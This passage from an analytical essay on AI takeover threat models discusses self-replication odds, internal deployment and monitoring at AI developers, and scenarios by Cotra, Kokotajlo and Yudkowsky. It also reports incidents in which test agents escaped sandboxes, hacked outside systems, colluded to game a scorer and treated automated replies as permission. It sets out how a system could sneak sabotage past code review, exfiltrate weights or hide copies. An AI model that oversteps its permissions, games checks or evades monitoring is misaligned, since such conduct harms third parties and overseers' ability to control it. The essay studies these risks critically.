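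A chain of three copies does not imply unlimited spread. Suppose each copy makes *n* attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The average number of new copies it leaves behind is

*R* = *n* × *s*,

and the population grows only if *R* is above 1. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, attempts succeeded 9% of the time at the second step of a chain and 6% at the third, leaving out refusals. At 6%, each copy would need at least 17 attempts. If refusals count as failures, the success rate at the third step falls to about 1.4%, and each copy would need about 70.

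There might be enough time for that many attempts. According to Air and colleagues, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. They think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable. They did not test this step, and instead gave the agents the address of a server with one simple weakness and none of the usual defences. A rogue system would have to find its own targets, and only a small share of the servers on the internet have the chips to run these models.

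All these tests measure whether a model can replicate when told to, so they provide little evidence about the motive premise. The UK institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

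Developers give self-replication less weight in their safety policies than they used to. OpenAI has moved it to a category that does not delay releases, and Anthropic no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards. This looks like an odd time to relax, because the most recent closed model in each family does much better than earlier ones. Still, developers may reasonably focus their policies on more immediate dangers.

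### When the weights are already public

An agent on an open-weight model starts in a much better position to survive. If it runs on the customer's own machine, its weights are a file on that machine, and an agent that can copy files may be able to copy itself. The customer can still turn the machine off, and a hosting company can close an account, but nobody can withdraw the model from everyone. The developer also loses most of its influence over how people use the model. The UK AI Security Institute explains that people can cheaply remove trained refusals and disable any monitoring, and that the developer cannot repair weaknesses found after release.

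Such a model is cheap to run. Air and colleagues put the rent for a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy running all year on its own chip would need to earn roughly $9,000 to $18,000 to cover its rent. A system with the abilities Karnofsky imagines could easily earn that, since it could do any remote job. It is much less certain that today's smaller models could earn it without a customer to find them work.

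Open models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones. Using outside data from 2025, the UK institute estimated that they were four to eight months behind. The four-month figure comes from a broad index of benchmarks. The eight-month figure is an upper bound and comes from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. One explanation the institute offers for the difference is that open models struggle more with long tasks. If so, the longer gap is more relevant here, because surviving without an owner is a very long task.

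The gap was smaller on the single task that Air and colleagues set, where Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both scored 33%. But GPT-5.4's score is based on only the 36 runs it did not refuse, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far higher than both.

The gap between closed and open models limits how long secret weights can protect anyone. Suppose a certain level of ability is enough for a system to survive on its own once it has its weights. Closed models will probably reach that level first, while their developers can still switch them off. If the gap stays the same, open models will reach it four to eight months later, and no one will be able to switch them all off. People could use those months to fix insecure servers and improve detection, with help from the stronger closed models. The gap might grow, for instance if the companies that publish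 the best open models stop doing so.

### What a public agent still has to find

| Premise | Agent on a closed model | Agent on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Not supplied | Not supplied by the position, but anyone can retrain the model to have one |
| Channel | Supplied by the customer's tools and accounts | Supplied in the same way |
| Acquisition | Easier, because the agent starts with some money, credentials and contacts | Easier in the same way |
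| Survival | The main obstacle, since the developer holds the weights and can stop the model | Much easier, but the agent needs hardware that nobody takes back |
| Decisive strength | Not supplied | Not supplied, and the model is probably some months behind the best |

Even an open model would have to do more than survive to take over. Many ordinary people can rent a server and keep a program running on it without threatening any government. A rogue population would still have to grow to roughly the size Karnofsky describes and overcome resistance from people who had noticed it by then and any AI systems still on their side.

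An agent running on a closed model might survive for a while by doing nothing suspicious. In Karnofsky's scenario, the systems mostly behave well while people deploy more of them and give them more to control, and they act only when they are likely to win. But waiting is risky for a system that does not hold its own weights, because developers regularly replace their models for ordinary commercial reasons. Its opportunity would have to come before it is retired, or its successor would have to share its goal.

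## Starting inside the developer's own systems

Unlike a public agent, a system that works on its developer's next model might influence what replaces it. It may write part of the training code, choose some of the training data, or run the tests used to decide whether the new model is ready.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most capable systems internally first, and think some may never be released. A company might gain more by using a system to automate its researchers' work than by selling access to it.

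### How internal deployment differs

Companies usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, and they may limit its internet access, its memory or its ability to run code. Staff can use the model before these safeguards are in place. They may also use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with every request. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so researchers who want the most capable assistant have a reason to loosen them. The company also risks less damage to its reputation when no customer will see the results.

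Missing tests are a bigger problem for takeover risk than missing refusals. Refusals keep users from doing harm with a model, and their absence does not by itself make the model seek power. Stix and colleagues warn that a company may discover what an internal system can do only by using it, after people have already built it into their work.

"Privileged access" means that some users can use a system before outsiders can. These users might be the whole staff, a few teams or only the company's leaders, and a smaller group leaves fewer people to notice something odd. Other AI systems can also be users, and might be the only ones. "Privileged application" is what the users do with the system, which ranges from asking it occasional questions to replacing entire teams.

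Much of this is conjecture. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that no public evidence showed what internal systems could access. They had better evidence that internal use can last a long time, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

### What code, compute and weights contribute

A system with access to the developer's code can influence its successors. It already proposes code changes every day as part of its job, so to pass its goals on to the next model, it only needs to propose a change that would do this and that reviewers accept. A system outside the company would have to break in or persuade an employee to change the training.

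Human engineers normally review AI-written code before it enters the shared codebase, although Stix and colleagues think the volume may become too large for them to review. If reviewers had an independent 95% chance of catching each sabotaged change, a system that tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one past them. This assumes that the changes they caught looked like ordinary bugs and made nobody suspicious, whereas a detected break-in from outside could not be explained that way.

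One bad change would not let a misaligned system choose its successor's goals. Developers don't know how to give a model exactly the goals they want, and a misaligned system would face the same problem with less freedom to experiment. Weakening the successor's safety training, or the tests that would reveal a fault, would probably be easier. That could leave the successor misaligned but not necessarily willing to help its predecessor.

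An AI system inside the company doesn't need money to rent machines, because it already runs on hardware its developer has paid for. A rogue agent outside the company has to earn an income, open accounts and find a host that will keep it running. Stix and colleagues think a system that helps to train its successor would probably get a lot of compute. It would then only have to disguise what some of its computing jobs were for.

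How much computing the system could hide depends on the task. Planning might fit into spare capacity, but training a frontier model uses so many chips for so long that researchers waiting for chips would ask who had them. The machines also stay in the developer's building, where people can cut the power.

To steal a model's weights, an outside agent would have to break into the data centre, find the weights and send them out, whereas a system that already loads weights for its experiments would only have to send them out. It would still have to get them past any limit on outgoing data. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, so copying it out under a limit of ten gigabytes a day would take 200 days.

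A system with access to both its weights and compute could start an unmonitored copy on the developer's own machines, without sending anything out. Stix and colleagues list concealed copies among the things a *scheming* system might create. A scheming system is one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend. The copy would still be on the developer's machines, so it would last only until somebody found it.

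A system can do more with code, weights and compute together than with each separately. Without compute, it could use the code to propose a different successor but couldn't train one, and it couldn't run a copy of the weights. A developer can therefore weaken the system's position considerably by splitting up access to the three. For example, agents that write training code could query a model through an internal service without being able to read its weights. Some research can't be done this way, because studying what happens inside a model requires reading its weights.

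None of these resources gives the system a motive for takeover. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) applies only to a system that the developer uses for AI research, that is highly capable, and that is misaligned and inclined to scheme. Internal deployment provides the first of these conditions, but anyone writing a takeover scenario has to argue separately for the other two.

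### Cotra's scenario, *AI 2027* and Sable

Three well-known scenarios begin on a developer's machines, but they give the AI very different permissions. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do whatever a scientist can do at a computer. During the "lab" phase, Alex is more confined than most commercial agents. It runs on Magma's servers and sees only downloaded copies of parts of the internet, and engineers can easily shut it down or restore an earlier version.

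Magma rewards Alex when people judge its results and behaviour to be good. Because people make mistakes, Alex sometimes gets more reward by deceiving them, and it learns to do this while appearing safe. It passes every safety test that Magma can devise.

Magma then connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to the internet and sets them to work on chips, robots and AI software. Magma uses their discoveries and earnings to run more copies. The staff soon understand so little of the work that they judge it by crude measures such as profits. By now Alex has permission to send emails, make payments and order chemicals and synthetic DNA, and it does all of these. Eventually the copies are likely enough to win that they can expect more reward from seizing control of their rewards than from continuing to please people. They might take over the data centre that records the rewards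 and defend it by force.

Cotra thinks takeover is more likely than not if companies race to train the most powerful models they can, their training method keeps working as models grow, and they take only basic precautions against takeover. She adopts the first and third assumptions to make the analysis clear, not because she believes them. If there were a 30% chance that all three held, her argument would imply a risk above 15% from such cases. She also calls the exact story very unlikely. Her main forecast has no sharp line between deploying one model and training the next.

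Alex gets most of its privileges after the lab phase, although the scenario is often read as one about a privileged insider. When that phase ends, Alex has great ability but almost no access. Magma then decides to connect it, which gives it a channel to act through and much of what it would otherwise have to acquire. How much the scenario assumes therefore depends on whether the reader takes the lab or deployment as the starting point.

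*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, keeps its systems inside the company for longer. A fictional developer, OpenBrain, uses each model to speed up work on the next. Eventually, a huge number of copies of Agent-4 do most of the research, faster than people can follow. Agent-4 is misaligned, and when OpenBrain has it design Agent-5, it makes Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

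Staff then find evidence against Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, governments come to rely on Agent-5, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 and replaces it with safer systems. The endings differ because OpenBrain either leaves Agent-4's internal access in place or withdraws it, so the scenario does not treat starting inside the company as enough for takeover.

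In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the developer runs an AI called Sable on an enormous number of chips to work on hard mathematical problems, but gives it little authority. Sable uses some of that time to make its own plans. It has no permission to act outside the developer's systems, so it has to find a way out and then get money and helpers.

| Scenario | Where the system runs | What it may touch | What it must still achieve |
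|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's Alex | Magma's data centre, first offline and later as many connected copies | Offline, only training tasks; once connected, research, payments, orders and email | Seize control of its rewards and defend it against people |
| *AI 2027*'s Agent-4 | OpenBrain's data centres | Research code, experiments and the design of its successor | Hide its aims, pass them on, and wait for people to trust the successor with real power |
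| Sable | Its developer's chips | Compute for the problems it has to solve | Escape, then obtain money, helpers and physical power |

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the setup because it is plausible and easy to write. Setting the story in the near future spared them from inventing decades of technology. They do not offer the story as a prediction. In *One Extinction Scenario*, they note that a few individually plausible choices can make a particular path very improbable. For example, a path that depends on ten choices, each with an 80% chance, has a probability of about 11%. Their case rests on the claim that almost all paths end in the same place.

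They give three other ways the story could begin. In one, a breakthrough in memory or in learning from data produces much more general systems. In another, progress stalls for years before someone finds a better algorithm. In the last, there is no breakthrough. AI systems spread through the economy, and people patch their faults as they appear, until the systems could cut humanity out if they coordinated.

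These alternatives mostly vary how capability arrives. Only the gradual one changes the systems' access, and it increases it, because parts of the economy already depend on them. The list therefore supports the claim that takeover doesn't depend on one particular technical advance, but it does little to show that access doesn't matter. For that second claim, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on their general argument that a superintelligence would find a way to take over. They say that optimistic stories tend to make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

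### How much of this access already exists

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures on how much of its own AI research its model Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means being able to complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, doing large parts under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

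About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This is close to the large population of AI researchers at one company that *AI 2027* describes, although people still supervise these agents and set their tasks.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which worked out Claude's share from Slack messages and other internal records. Dividing research into tasks differently could give a different percentage. A high figure also serves the company's interests, because it sells Claude and its chief executive is calling for slower AI development. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its key metrics, which should make future figures easier to trust.

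The 26% also measures how Anthropic uses Claude, not what Claude can access. An agent could lead the analysis of an experiment without access to model weights, but agents could hardly do this much research without access to code and compute. The figures therefore imply that *g*, the probability that a developer grants the assumed position, is high for a supervised research system with code and compute. They don't establish *g* for a system that can also read frontier weights, and they provide no evidence for a scenario in which nobody supervises the system.

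### Whether automated research soon produces a much stronger successor

Scenarios that start inside the developer assume that AI systems doing AI research will soon produce a much more capable successor, which scenarios with other starting points don't need to assume. Without that successor, an internal system would still have a better chance of acquiring resources and surviving, but it would have no obvious way to become strong enough to overcome everyone outside.

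Stix and colleagues give a rough calculation of how fast this could go. They take an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer can match last year's performance with a third of the training compute. They then suppose that an AI researcher raises the yearly gain to ninefold. A threefold gain would now take *t* years, where

9^*t* = 3,

so *t* = 0.5, and a year's progress would take six months.

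This triples the yearly multiplier, from 3 to 9, but only doubles the rate of progress, which they describe as tripling. Tripling the rate would give a gain of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 in a year and compress a year's progress into four months.

The calculation also holds the new pace constant, which leaves out the feedback that worries people most. In a real feedback loop, each system would speed up work on the next. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 60% as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then fit within

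12 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 30 months.

If each generation took 110% as long as the last, progress would slow down instead. The outcome depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Stix and colleagues cite a model by Eth and Davidson in which faster-than-exponential progress is plausible, but the result depends on quantities that nobody has measured well at the levels of automation in question.

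Work that AI does not speed up also limits the pace. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*).

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers. With *f* at 0.26, even infinitely fast AI would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. With *f* at 0.9 and *s* at 10, research would go about 5.3 times as fast. Treating Anthropic's percentages as shares of working time is crude, and the first result leaves out time saved on work where Claude only collaborates. Even so, the formula shows that the last tenth of the work can greatly limit the overall speedup, because it still takes as long as before.

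There is already some sign of such a limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), human review of that code has become the bottleneck. The increase in code therefore doesn't amount to an eightfold increase in progress, and some of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

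Developers could remove the bottleneck by letting AI systems review the code as well. That would speed up research, but it would also take the people most likely to notice sabotage out of the process. The premises that a much stronger successor arrives soon and that nobody catches the system are therefore correlated, so an estimate that treats them as independent will be too low.

*AI 2027* forecast that algorithmic progress would be about 50% faster by early 2026 than it would have been without AI systems doing research. Anthropic's figures measure who does the work, not how much sooner results arrive, so they don't test that forecast. The company says a system able to design and develop its own successor does not yet exist and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as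 AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) said it was unclear from the figures how close Anthropic thinks it is to such a system.

The evidence is thus much stronger for rapid automation than for a runaway loop. After a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, it is unwise to assume that people will still lead most of the research in a few years, but the rise does not show how much better the resulting models will be.

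### Whether the developer can watch and revoke

An internal system runs on its developer's own machines, among people who understand AI. The developer can record everything it does and withdraw its access at any time, without asking a customer or a foreign hosting company. On this view, inside an AI company is the worst place for a system to begin a takeover.

Anthropic's figures give the objection some support. An automated monitor checks every agent action on the platform before it takes effect. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, which is at least 21,000. A second system reads the records afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 to people.

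A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses harmful actions. It is also weak evidence about sabotage through permitted actions. An agent that slips a subtle flaw into a training script is doing its job of editing code, and the monitor would have to recognize the flaw to block the edit. People see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so detection depends almost entirely on how well the automated systems select transcripts for review.

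*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid control ineffective. It also warns that routine variation in how people work can gradually erode the independence of safeguards. Faster research makes delays more dangerous because it gives monitors less time to notice a plot. If monitors had a 5% chance each week of noticing a plot, one that took 26 weeks would go unnoticed about 26% of the time, while one that took 4 weeks would go unnoticed about 81% of the time.

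Even when people notice something wrong, they have to be willing to act. Switching off a system that leads a quarter of the research would be expensive, especially if a competitor kept going, and the evidence might be ambiguous. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The pause shows that a developer can intervene, and sometimes will despite the expense, but it came after the models had already done the hacking.

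The developer's response can also make the next attempt harder to spot. Cotra considers what would happen if Magma caught an early attempt to seize control and penalised it in training. She thinks this would probably teach Alex to be more patient. The penalty would apply only to attempts that fail. Restricting Alex's access would avoid this problem but would mean less research.

Outsiders depend largely on what the company tells them. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the office in writing.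 The law lets developers decide what access an internal system gets. The European Union's code of practice commits companies that sign it voluntarily to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to protect the model's weights against insiders, including the model itself. But the code concerns models that companies place on the European market, so a model that its developer never releases may fall outside it.

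### Power inside a company and power over the world

A system could control its developer without controlling anyone else. The developer would still depend on electricity, banks, suppliers and courts, and a government could raid its offices or seize its data centres. If the system runs only on machines in places the government knows about, it may be easier to defeat than a weaker system with copies scattered across several countries.

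Stix and colleagues describe a system that gradually gathers compute and other agents, gains covert control of the company and then launches cyberattacks on infrastructure around the world. They give good reasons why the developer might be unable to regain control, with perhaps millions of copies at work across the company and its partners. They say much less about why governments would also fail, which a takeover requires. The system would still need physical power, or people willing to use it on the system's behalf.

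The objection is weaker if the company has become unusually powerful. Stix and colleagues worry that an AI company could rival states in cyber operations and intelligence analysis, and that governments could grow dependent on it. They are mainly concerned with people abusing this power, but an AI system that secretly directed the company would have it too. If progress came almost entirely from better software, the company would not need new data centres for it, so outsiders might not notice until late.

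Cotra answers the objection differently, by having the company in her story send its system's work out into the world. Copies of Alex design chips and robots for Magma, and people build them. A system inside a developer that only sold a coding assistant would have much less to work with than a system inside a developer whose models already ran factories or advised generals.

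## How permissions grow after the start

A system may gain more access than it starts with. It might break into systems that its operators meant to keep it out of, or people might find it useful and give it more access. If either happens easily enough, a system that starts with only a chat window could end up in much the same position as one that starts with access to its developer's internal systems.

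The starting point matters more when each further step is harder. Suppose a system outside the developer must get past four boundaries before it can do serious harm, while a system inside must get past only one, and the chance of getting past each boundary is *q*, independent of the others. The outside system's chance of success is *q*⁴ and the inside system's is *q*. If *q* is 0.3, the inside system is about 37 times as likely to succeed. If *q* is 0.9, it is only about 1.4 times as likely.

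Some evidence about *q* appeared in the summer of 2026, nearly all of it from cybersecurity tests in which the assigned task was to break into computers.

### Access that agents took during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents in their tests had reached real people or computer systems outside the exercise. Their published accounts are *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Incident Report* (AISI).

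| Who ran the tests | Access intended | Access reached | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolated virtual computers without internet access | The internet, administrator rights on an OpenAI research cluster, and dozens of Hugging Face's servers | Reduced safeguards, and many tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
| Anthropic | A simulated network without internet access | Live systems belonging to three organisations | Standard safeguards off, and an internet connection left open by mistake |
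| AISI | A simulated network, with internet access for downloading tools | Real people and public software projects | Developers' cyber filters off, and faulty prompts in some runs |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved. The agents behind most of the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity within days. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how far it went. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the attack, almost eight weeks after the first unintended connection.

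METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, studied what the agents were trying to do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages without authorisation, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI, it made no such check, so agents that already had the right answer gained nothing by continuing.

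Karnofsky's scenario is vague about how separate copies would find one another and combine their efforts. These agents did both without being instructed to. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. That resembles the acquisition premise, since the agents were gathering resources for general use. Still, all of this activity served to pass a test, and Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation covered one week of activity and did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

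OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation, and disclosed them on 30 July. Four involved the same company, where Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 released a program that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model also broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

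The open connection was part of these models' starting access, so they didn't have to escape from anything, although nobody knew about the connection and the prompt told them that it did not exist. They gained access to the organisations on the other side. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, but the company's evidence supports it for most of the runs, since the models had been told that they were in a simulation and that their job was to break in. The conclusion fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four of its runs the model eventually recognised that the target company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.

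AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so the only boundary was what they had permission to do with it. According to OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took part, the prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not forbid other uses of the internet. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused.

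AISI found no evidence that the runs caused harm, and stopped all of them within about an hour of its first alert on 28 July. The set-up was partly to blame, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. In other runs, the agent had all the instructions it needed and went out of bounds anyway. AISI cannot tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

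Difficult tasks seem to have contributed at OpenAI too. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. Ordinary customers also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, though rarely when the agent has been assigned to break into computers.

The three cases show that a system may not stay within its starting permissions. Agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate gained a public agent's access to the internet, and then part of an insider's access to the company's research machines. A takeover scenario therefore can't be dismissed just because the system starts out confined.

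These cases provide much less support for a lasting bid for power. The agents were pursuing assigned tasks, and the organisations testing them ended the runs once they understood what was happening. Those organisations had also switched off or reduced the protections that customers' agents normally run with. Anthropic believes its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. If so, *q* could be much lower for a public agent than for the same model in a test.

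### Tests built to repeat the behaviour

AISI then tried to reproduce this kind of behaviour in a simulation, where it could do no damage. On 28 September, it reported that OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on outside software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. AISI had again turned off the filters designed to block such attacks. When it later rewrote the instructions to list the only parts of the environment that were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

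Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement because it gives a person a chance to say no. But it helps little if nobody reads the question, and many companies that run agents overnight will have nobody awake to read it.

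AISI thinks the test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. This could bias the result either way, because a model might attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or less freely if it suspects someone is watching.

AISI tested how far models could get if they tried to overstep their permissions, which is a separate question from how often they do so. The test, whose results were published in December 2026, used a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted weakness. The models' task was to gain administrative control of the network's research section. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The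 median cost of a success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Because of a configuration error, the models in this test began further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login details. The better position made no measurable difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which lacked the skill to exploit it. We can't tell how much it helped the two Astra models, because neither was also tested from outside. AISI plans to compare both starting positions in the next version. That would measure how much the starting position matters for one narrow task, an effect that people have to guess in most arguments about takeover.

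The figures do not apply directly to real companies, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and no security team was looking for intruders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable team.

### When an agent loses its instructions

A system can also exceed its permissions because the text it is working from no longer includes them. An agent on a long task produces more text than its model can take in at once, so the software around it may replace the history with a summary. A summary that records the goal and the progress can look complete even if it omits a prohibition.

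In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens next, in the experiment whose main result Bouke's review reports. They independently varied whether the agent was under pressure (such as a deadline), whether the limits on its authority stayed in view or dropped out of the summary, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. Five models each attempted six kinds of task, such as sorting email or releasing software, five times under each of the eight combinations, for a total of 1,200 runs. The agent could act legitimately throughout every run.

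| Limits on the agent's authority | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| In view | 0% | 9.3% |
| Missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

Each figure is the share of 300 runs in which the agent did something unauthorised. The zeros are less impressive than they look, because an agent cannot take an action that the simulation does not offer. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the limits were missing and the action was possible.

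The researchers then did 250 runs across ten new kinds of task, with all three factors present. The rate was 62%, ranging from 30% for the most cautious model to 92% for the least. In one task, the operator asked for a plan to restore an earlier version of a company's live software and told the agent not to carry it out. The summary left out that prohibition, and agents carried out the plan in all 25 runs. When Ying and colleagues repeated the 250 runs with the limits kept in view, no agent overstepped. The 9.3% in the first experiment suggests that this result would not hold for every task.

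None of this measures the kind of loss of control involved in a takeover. Ying and colleagues count any unauthorised effect outside the agent that nothing prevents as loss of control, even the deletion of three emails, and all the effects in their study were simulated. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, most such events would be deviations at worst, and people could stop the agent immediately afterwards.

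An agent that has lost a prohibition is also not defying anyone. The 55% and 62% figures describe what these models do when they have a goal and a suitable tool and nothing in their context forbids using it, so they are weak evidence of whether the models would break a rule they knew. The experimenters removed the prohibitions deliberately, so the study does not show how often ordinary summaries lose them. It does show that an instruction is a fragile way to limit an agent. Ying and colleagues recommend keeping the limits permanently in the agent's context, but an operator who can withhold the access altogether does not need to rely on the agent's memory.

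### Access that people grant

AISI's July tests also illustrate how the same permission can become more dangerous when newer models can do more with it. The institute had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

More often, people will extend a system's access themselves. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in complex, high-stakes work, with broader access and less supervision. They think society will probably enter a "state of vulnerability" unless people manage this carefully. In that state, AI systems have been given enough access to cause loss of control, or could take it.

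At this point the systems might all be working well, and the people who rely on them might be delighted. Loss of control then requires a catalyst, which could be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction". For example, a system that balances a whole continent's electricity supply might fail after a bad update. This route doesn't need the motive premise, because the system has no motive, but it doesn't end in takeover either.

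They argue that even a solution to the alignment problem would leave the occasional malfunction, and that society is therefore highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. The arithmetic behind such an argument is simple. If the chance of a serious catalyst is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 1% a year, the total risk is about 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. But if safeguards halved *p* every year from the same starting point, the total would never exceed 2%. A yearly risk that never reaches zero therefore makes the event inevitable only if it also falls slowly or not at all. That might well happen if systems keep changing and each new one brings new faults.

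Stix and colleagues do not expect society to leave the state of vulnerability once it enters. They recommend holding it in "perennial suspension" with tests before deployment, limits on what systems can affect, constant monitoring and emergency plans that people can activate quickly. This is demanding because institutions would have to remain careful for generations about systems that nearly always work.

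### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* gave an earlier account of granted access. Its first part starts from the fact that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals people can measure. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to reduce crime, and easier to train one to persuade people than to help them find out what is true.

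At first, raising the measure also advances the real goal, so people are pleased with the results and delegate more. As the systems improve, they find ways to raise the measure without achieving the goal. For example, companies earn more of their profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and police statistics improve because victims stop complaining. People may sense that something is wrong, but to correct it they would have to rely on advisers and institutions that pursue similar measures. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over society's direction, and nobody could identify a particular day when AI took over.

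The systems in this scenario do what people trained them to do, which is partly why the scenario is hard to interrupt. None of them steals access or hides a plan, and none needs to have power as a goal.

In the second part, Christiano reintroduces a motive by supposing that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, since such systems would have good reason to perform well during testing. They would at first gain influence by being useful, and eventually society might depend on so many of them that it could not recover if a large number failed together. They would then have less reason to cooperate, and a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could set off a chain of failures in which each system expects the others to defect. People would have given these systems their positions, so they would not have to break in anywhere, but they would have to conceal their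 goals.

Ordinary experience seems to support the first part better. Schools teach to the test and companies massage their quarterly figures, even without AI. But people also replace bad measures, sometimes after a scandal, which counts against the idea that the process can't be reversed. Nobody has shown that AI systems will get better at exploiting measures faster than people, with help from other AI systems, get better at repairing them, as Christiano's story requires.

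### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions have always needed people. An economy needs workers and customers, a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.

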